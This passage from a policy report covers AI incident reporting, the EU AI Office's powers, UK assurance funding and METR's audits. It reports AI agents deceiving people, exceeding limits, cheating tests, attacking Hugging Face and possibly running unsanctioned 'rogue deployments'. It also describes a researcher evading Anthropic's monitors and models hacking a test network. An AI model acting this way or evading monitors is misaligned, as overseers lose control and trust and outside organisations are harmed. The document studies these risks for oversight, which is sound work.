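The other doubt is whether the reporting rules cover models that a company never sells. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank cep, Anselm Küsters concludes that the exemption probably puts the Hugging Face attack outside the reporting rules, because an unreleased model led it.

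The Commission takes a wider view, and told Soares that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. That is a natural reading for a model that later goes on sale, since many of its dangers appear during training, but it is harder to apply to a model that is never sold. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market, and that there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before a model reaches the market.

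The Commission has an easier argument about Hugging Face, because some of the agents ran on a public model. By early September, neither OpenAI nor the Commission had said whether the wiki agents ran on a released model.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that lawyers are unsure whether this includes a model that escapes from a closed test. The Act defines real-world testing as testing outside a laboratory in order to gather data. An agent that breaks into a company by accident is outside the laboratory, but its developer did not send it there to gather data, so the wording favours applying the exemption.

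There are good reasons to exempt research. A university group should not have to complete a product safety file before trying a new training method, and laboratories may run fewer tests if they fear the paperwork. But developers also give their newest models risky tasks during tests, sometimes with safeguards removed, so tests produce some of the best evidence about how those models fail. If the exemption covers reporting, the Act requires detailed evidence about products but lets companies withhold evidence about their strongest models.

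The EU could exempt experiments from product rules but still require developers to report any experiment that affects someone else's computers. Developers would not need permission to run tests, and they could keep contained failures private. According to MLex, lawmakers and legal experts are already debating whether to update the Act to cover models in testing.

### What the AI Office can demand

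Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to act without waiting for reports. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Maria Federica Martino Lena, 2026) lists its main powers: the Office can demand documents under Article 91, evaluate a model itself under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market.

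The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation. Supplying incomplete information can also lead to a fine.

Procedural rules took effect on 10 August. They cover how developers must give access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts to help evaluate it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. These experts could matter because the office is small. Ana Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, and The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. Before its new powers began, the office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some models, including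 Anthropic's Mythos.

The office first used those powers in August, when it demanded information from leading developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It sent the requests to dozens of companies (Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026)). It asked how developers secure their models, whether they allow independent outside testing and how they monitor models in use. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape.

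OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), writes that both had volunteered documents about their agents' attacks on other organisations, but that the AI Office found these insufficient. The AI Office has an advantage here over the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI could refuse requests for records.

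Some of the other powers are less useful for an incident in a laboratory. Recalling a model achieves nothing if the company never released it, and a company can shut down one model and carry on with another, as Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares. Pandit suggests that regulators could instead require specific precautions, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer fixes the problem.

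Martino Lena argues that developers make important judgements about what "safe" means and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose them as decisions. An official could therefore read every test result and still not learn why the company decided it had tested enough. Lena proposes a public classification of these choices, so that regulators could compare developers without telling them what to choose.

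### Who can read the reports

A report under Article 55 goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. National authorities that receive reports under Article 73 must pass them on to the Commission. Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and the Act does not require them to publish the reports, a summary or a count. California, by contrast, requires a yearly summary.

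Researchers have no right to see serious incident reports, because the AI Act has no equivalent of the Digital Services Act's rules on data access. Anyone living in the EU can request documents from the Commission under its general transparency rules, but it can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation. Both exceptions could easily apply to an incident report.

The Act's Scientific Panel of outside experts advises the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, and its members have signed confidentiality declarations. They can use what they learn to advise officials, but they can't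 freely share it with other researchers.

The Code of Practice is more useful to people who test models themselves. Its signatories agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models on the market, including versions with few safeguards, unless an equally safe model is already available. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test in good faith and meet certain conditions. Evaluators can normally publish after 30 business days.

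These promises resemble the two safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. The company still selects the evaluators, although it must publish its criteria, and the evaluators would not get access to a research model that the company never releases. They also have no right to read the company's incident reports, which could help them decide which failures to look for.

Meanwhile, volunteers without that information are looking for incidents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a group called Swarmchasers that says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Much of this lacks independent confirmation. The volunteers can read what the agents wrote, but for most of the sites they cannot tell which company was running the agents. A company filing a report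 on the Commission's template would be asked to name the model involved, but the officials who received the report would not have to share that information.

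## Public funding of assurance research in Britain

The European Union can demand evidence from AI developers by law, while Britain has put more effort into producing evidence itself. The British government gives grants for AI safety research and runs a laboratory that tests advanced models. It also wants to build up an industry of private firms that check AI systems for their customers.

### Three ways to check a safety claim

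A company that runs thousands of AI coding agents on its own servers might claim that they will not break into anyone else's computers. An outsider could check this claim by testing the agents, examining the company's practices or looking for flaws in its argument.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. The tester gives an agent a goal, such as reaching a protected file on a simulated network, and counts how often it succeeds. Success is good evidence that the agent has the skill, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance that it fails *n* runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An agent with a 22 percent success rate would still fail 12 runs in a row about 5 percent of the time. The count of successes can also be too high. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that the agent had cheated in some apparently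 successful runs on long tasks.

An audit checks whether a company does what it says. The auditor might read the alert log, interview the staff on call and try to evade the software that monitors the company's AI agents. A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to evade its monitors while playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled them with modest effort. METR says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had covered the researcher's own notes and brainstorming. Companies can read a model's written reasoning, so METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat. Testing the model alone would not have revealed the weaknesses the researcher found, because they were in Anthropic's software.

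A safety case is a structured argument from evidence to a safety claim. For the coding agents, the argument might be that they cannot leave their isolated environment, that a monitor will raise the alarm if one does, and that staff will then stop it in time. Suppose each safeguard fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000. But if any agent able to escape can also switch off the monitor, staff will never hear an alarm, and the chance that all three fail rises to 1 in 10. A reviewer should therefore examine how the parts of the argument depend on one another as well as the evidence for each.

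Anthropic made an argument of this kind in its February 2026 Risk Report. It claimed there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with access to some unpublished material and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the sample size and the wording of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

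METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. It was still right to criticise the argument, since a company that reuses a weak argument for each new model may not notice when the conclusion stops being true.

Incidents can reveal errors or gaps in all three kinds of evidence. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May 2026, which would have refuted a safety case that assumed they couldn't. An audit that checked only whether the alerts worked would have missed the decision of 27 June to let the test continue. Tests of resistance to attackers do not cover accidental deletions like the one at Replit.

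### The AI Security Institute's hacking test

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On 1 December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, a test that uses a simulated company network. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the aim as finding out whether models can compromise such a network unaided when the testers have not planted a way in.

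The Institute spent five months building the test network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Two OpenAI models solved the test the first time it was used, although the Institute had expected it to stay difficult for some time.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
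|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A model with a 78 percent chance of success on each run would have only about a 5 percent chance of solving 12 in a row, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, so its true success rate on this network is probably higher than 78 percent. Progress has been fast. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network, in a test reported in April.

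Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the Institute had intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The test is therefore strong evidence that the models can take over a well-defended network from inside, but weaker evidence that they can get inside.

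The error matters for OpenAI's rating of the two models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. One criterion for that rating is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. The Institute says its results support the rating, but the error made the beginning of the attack easier. It plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

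The network also had no security team trying to catch the intruder, and the Institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. A member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra to attack a company would face the safeguards and, at many companies, a security team. But Thesis9 reports that the Institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than this network required. Both Astra models devised and tested their own ideas and built their own tools, which the Institute had not seen in earlier tests of this type.

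GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. The Institute acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on Sol, so it can certainly take part in a real attack.

This is a good example of public testing because the Institute published the number of runs, the costs and its own mistake. The timing was less helpful. The Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November but did not publish its results until two weeks after OpenAI released its own safety document for the model on 17 November.

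### Grants for outside researchers

The AI Security Institute also pays for research elsewhere. Its largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, funds work on making AI systems do what people intend. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the Institute chose the recipients. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 received funding.

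| Programme | Money | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million; £50,000 to £1 million each | 60 projects in fields from mathematics to economics |
| Systemic Safety Grants | Up to £200,000 each | 20 projects on protecting infrastructure and society |
| Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 each | Universities and nonprofits studying AI security |

One recipient is LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in ordinary language. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are using the economics of incentives and information to study rules for AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method that should make it easier to predict what sort of model will result.

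This is mostly research into building safer systems, but some of it could make systems easier to check. An auditor could read the exchanges inside LawZero's system, and a safety case could rely on the Stanford method if its predictions held up. As the Institute describes them, none of the three projects uses records of real incidents.

The Institute has so far described the projects' aims but not their findings. It announced that applications for another round would open in the summer. However, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though other academic grants should follow. Gaps in funding are a particular problem for assurance research because a method that works on one generation of models needs testing again on the next.

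The first programme was the Systemic Safety Grants, which the government launched at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 with its research funding agency and the Alan Turing Institute, according to Computer Weekly. The grants support independent research into protecting services such as healthcare, transport and financial markets from AI failures, as the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* explains. There were 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, so the grants total at most £4 million.

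The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 for work on problems such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* says that applicants should propose research that would not happen without the money. The institute normally pays recipients monthly in arrears, after they report on their progress. That protects taxpayers, but a small nonprofit might struggle to pay salaries while it waits.

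### The plan for private assurance firms

The Institute cannot check every AI system that a British hospital or bank might buy. In September 2025 the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* set out a plan to expand the market for independent firms that check AI systems. The government promised to bring together a consortium that would work towards an assurance profession, to define the skills assessors need, and to set up an AI Assurance Innovation Fund for eight sectors.

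The £11 million fund will support new ways of assuring AI, according to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026). MLex's *UK setting up AI assurance fund, investing in regulatory capability* (2025) reported that applications would open in the spring and that regulators would receive a further £2.7 million to build their own expertise. If the fund kept to that timetable, its first projects have had only a few months to produce results.

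Ministers have an economic motive as well as a safety one. In the UK Parliament's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark said the assurance market could add up to £18.8 billion to the economy by 2035 if Britain overcame the barriers to its growth. A larger market might not produce better checks. Without agreed standards, a company could choose the most lenient assessor, and assessors who found too many faults could lose business.

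A recognised profession could reduce that danger by setting standards and expelling members who ignored them. By June 2026 the consortium had divided up the work, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* by techUK, a trade association for technology companies. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads on professional standards, the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute lead on measurement, and techUK leads the industry advisory group. Industry advice is useful because assessors need to understand the products, but techUK's members include companies that would have to pass the checks.

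### Levels of assurance

Audits can differ greatly in how much they establish. One auditor may spend a week testing a finished product, while another has permanent access to the company's internal records. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and more than 30 co-authors propose a four-level scale to make the difference clear.

Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Level 4 is "treaty-grade", meaning strong enough to support an agreement between countries that do not trust each other. The auditor depends less on the company's honesty at higher levels. At Level 1, an auditor may have to accept the company's word that it has supplied all the relevant records, while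 the checks at Level 4 would run continuously and should work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

A low level on the cover of the Hugging Face investigation, for example, would have shown readers how limited the investigation was. But a level describes how thorough the checking was, not how safe the company is, so a company could fail a very thorough audit.

### METR's assessment of four companies

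In May 2026, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report*, a trial assessment of what could go wrong with all the agents already at work inside a company, including any the company might never sell. Most risk assessments cover one model at the time of its release. For the report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with unpublished information about how the companies used them.

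METR divided the problem into three questions:

- What harmful actions were the agents capable of?
- Would they attempt such actions?
- Could an attempt succeed despite the company's monitoring and safeguards?

METR assessed the agents' abilities using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. The agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategy and stealth. To assess how agents behaved, METR collected incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests. It graded each incident by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it had tried to hide this. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which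 an agent had done something extreme to gain long-term power.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

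The Hugging Face attack two months later fits this assessment fairly well. The agents carried on for days without OpenAI's staff understanding what was happening, but they did not stay hidden once staff investigated, and their goal seems to have been to satisfy a scorer rather than gain power. Because the attack could easily have contradicted METR's conclusions but didn't, it gives them some support, though one case can't prove that METR estimated the risk correctly.

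The private incident reports were an important part of METR's evidence because public databases do not contain them. METR suggests repeating the exercise periodically, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second one for August to October 2026.

### Who pays and who grants access

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to go easy on it. METR accepts no payment for its assessments. It says it is funded mainly by donations and takes none from employees of leading AI companies. It also reports having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which is roughly twice the value of the Alignment Project.

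METR discloses that it still uses large amounts of free computing credit from AI companies. Losing this credit would hurt, because the research it supports would otherwise be expensive. AVERI, Brundage's auditing institute, instead accepts donations from AI company employees. The Decoder quotes Brundage as saying that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may be true, but employees often own shares in their company, and a damaging audit could reduce the value of those shares.

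Government money avoids much of this. The AI Security Institute is a public body and one of METR's donors. But OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Institute's Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also contributed. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* presents this as international cooperation. The money goes to outside researchers rather than to the Institute's testers, and there is no sign that it affected the Zero Energy results, which were unflattering about the dangers of OpenAI's models. Even so, it would be better if the organisation that tests a company's models did not also raise money from that company.

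Access is the harder problem, because an AI company can often refuse to let outsiders in, or to invite them back, however independent their funding. By contrast, the law requires a listed company to have a financial audit, although the company pays its own auditor, which is a clear conflict of interest. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an early post on the Alignment Forum, said that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight". METR's work has since become much more ambitious, but METR still can't compel a company to hand over a document.

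Assessing several companies together may help a little, because a company that dropped out would attract attention. A legal duty to admit qualified auditors would help more. The law would have to stop companies from choosing the friendliest auditor, perhaps by letting a public body appoint one.

Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving auditors access. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's keys to public AI models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but an auditor with deep access to several leading companies would be an attractive target. Public funding could pay for both auditors and secure places for them to work.

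### The missing incident reports

British researchers can use the Institute's tests to study what models can do, but the government has been slower to collect reports of what goes wrong in ordinary use. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, called for an AI incident reporting system. UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents* lists events the science and technology department might not hear about, including failures of AI in public services, discrimination by general-purpose models, and harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists.

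Tommy Shaffer Shane, writing for the Centre, suggested that the department start with the most urgent gap and build the technical means to collect and respond to reports. The system could eventually gather reports from all British regulators. This modest start would have been cheaper than asking every company to report everything at once. The system would also have let officials notice when the same model caused trouble in, for example, both a school and a clinic, which separate regulators could easily miss.

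No general system of this kind appears to have followed. In its September 2025 roadmap, the government committed money and staff to assurance, but its three main promises did not include incident reporting. Later that month the Centre published a report on Britain's readiness for AI emergencies. In *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Whittaker summarises the report's warning that major incidents, such as disruption to critical infrastructure, are becoming more likely as AI grows more powerful and widespread.

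Incident reports would make Britain's spending on testing more effective. If several councils reported that a benefits chatbot had given claimants wrong advice, for example, the innovation fund could pay for a test for that failure, and assessors could run it before another council bought the system. If the complaints continued after the chatbot passed, the assessors would know their test was missing something.
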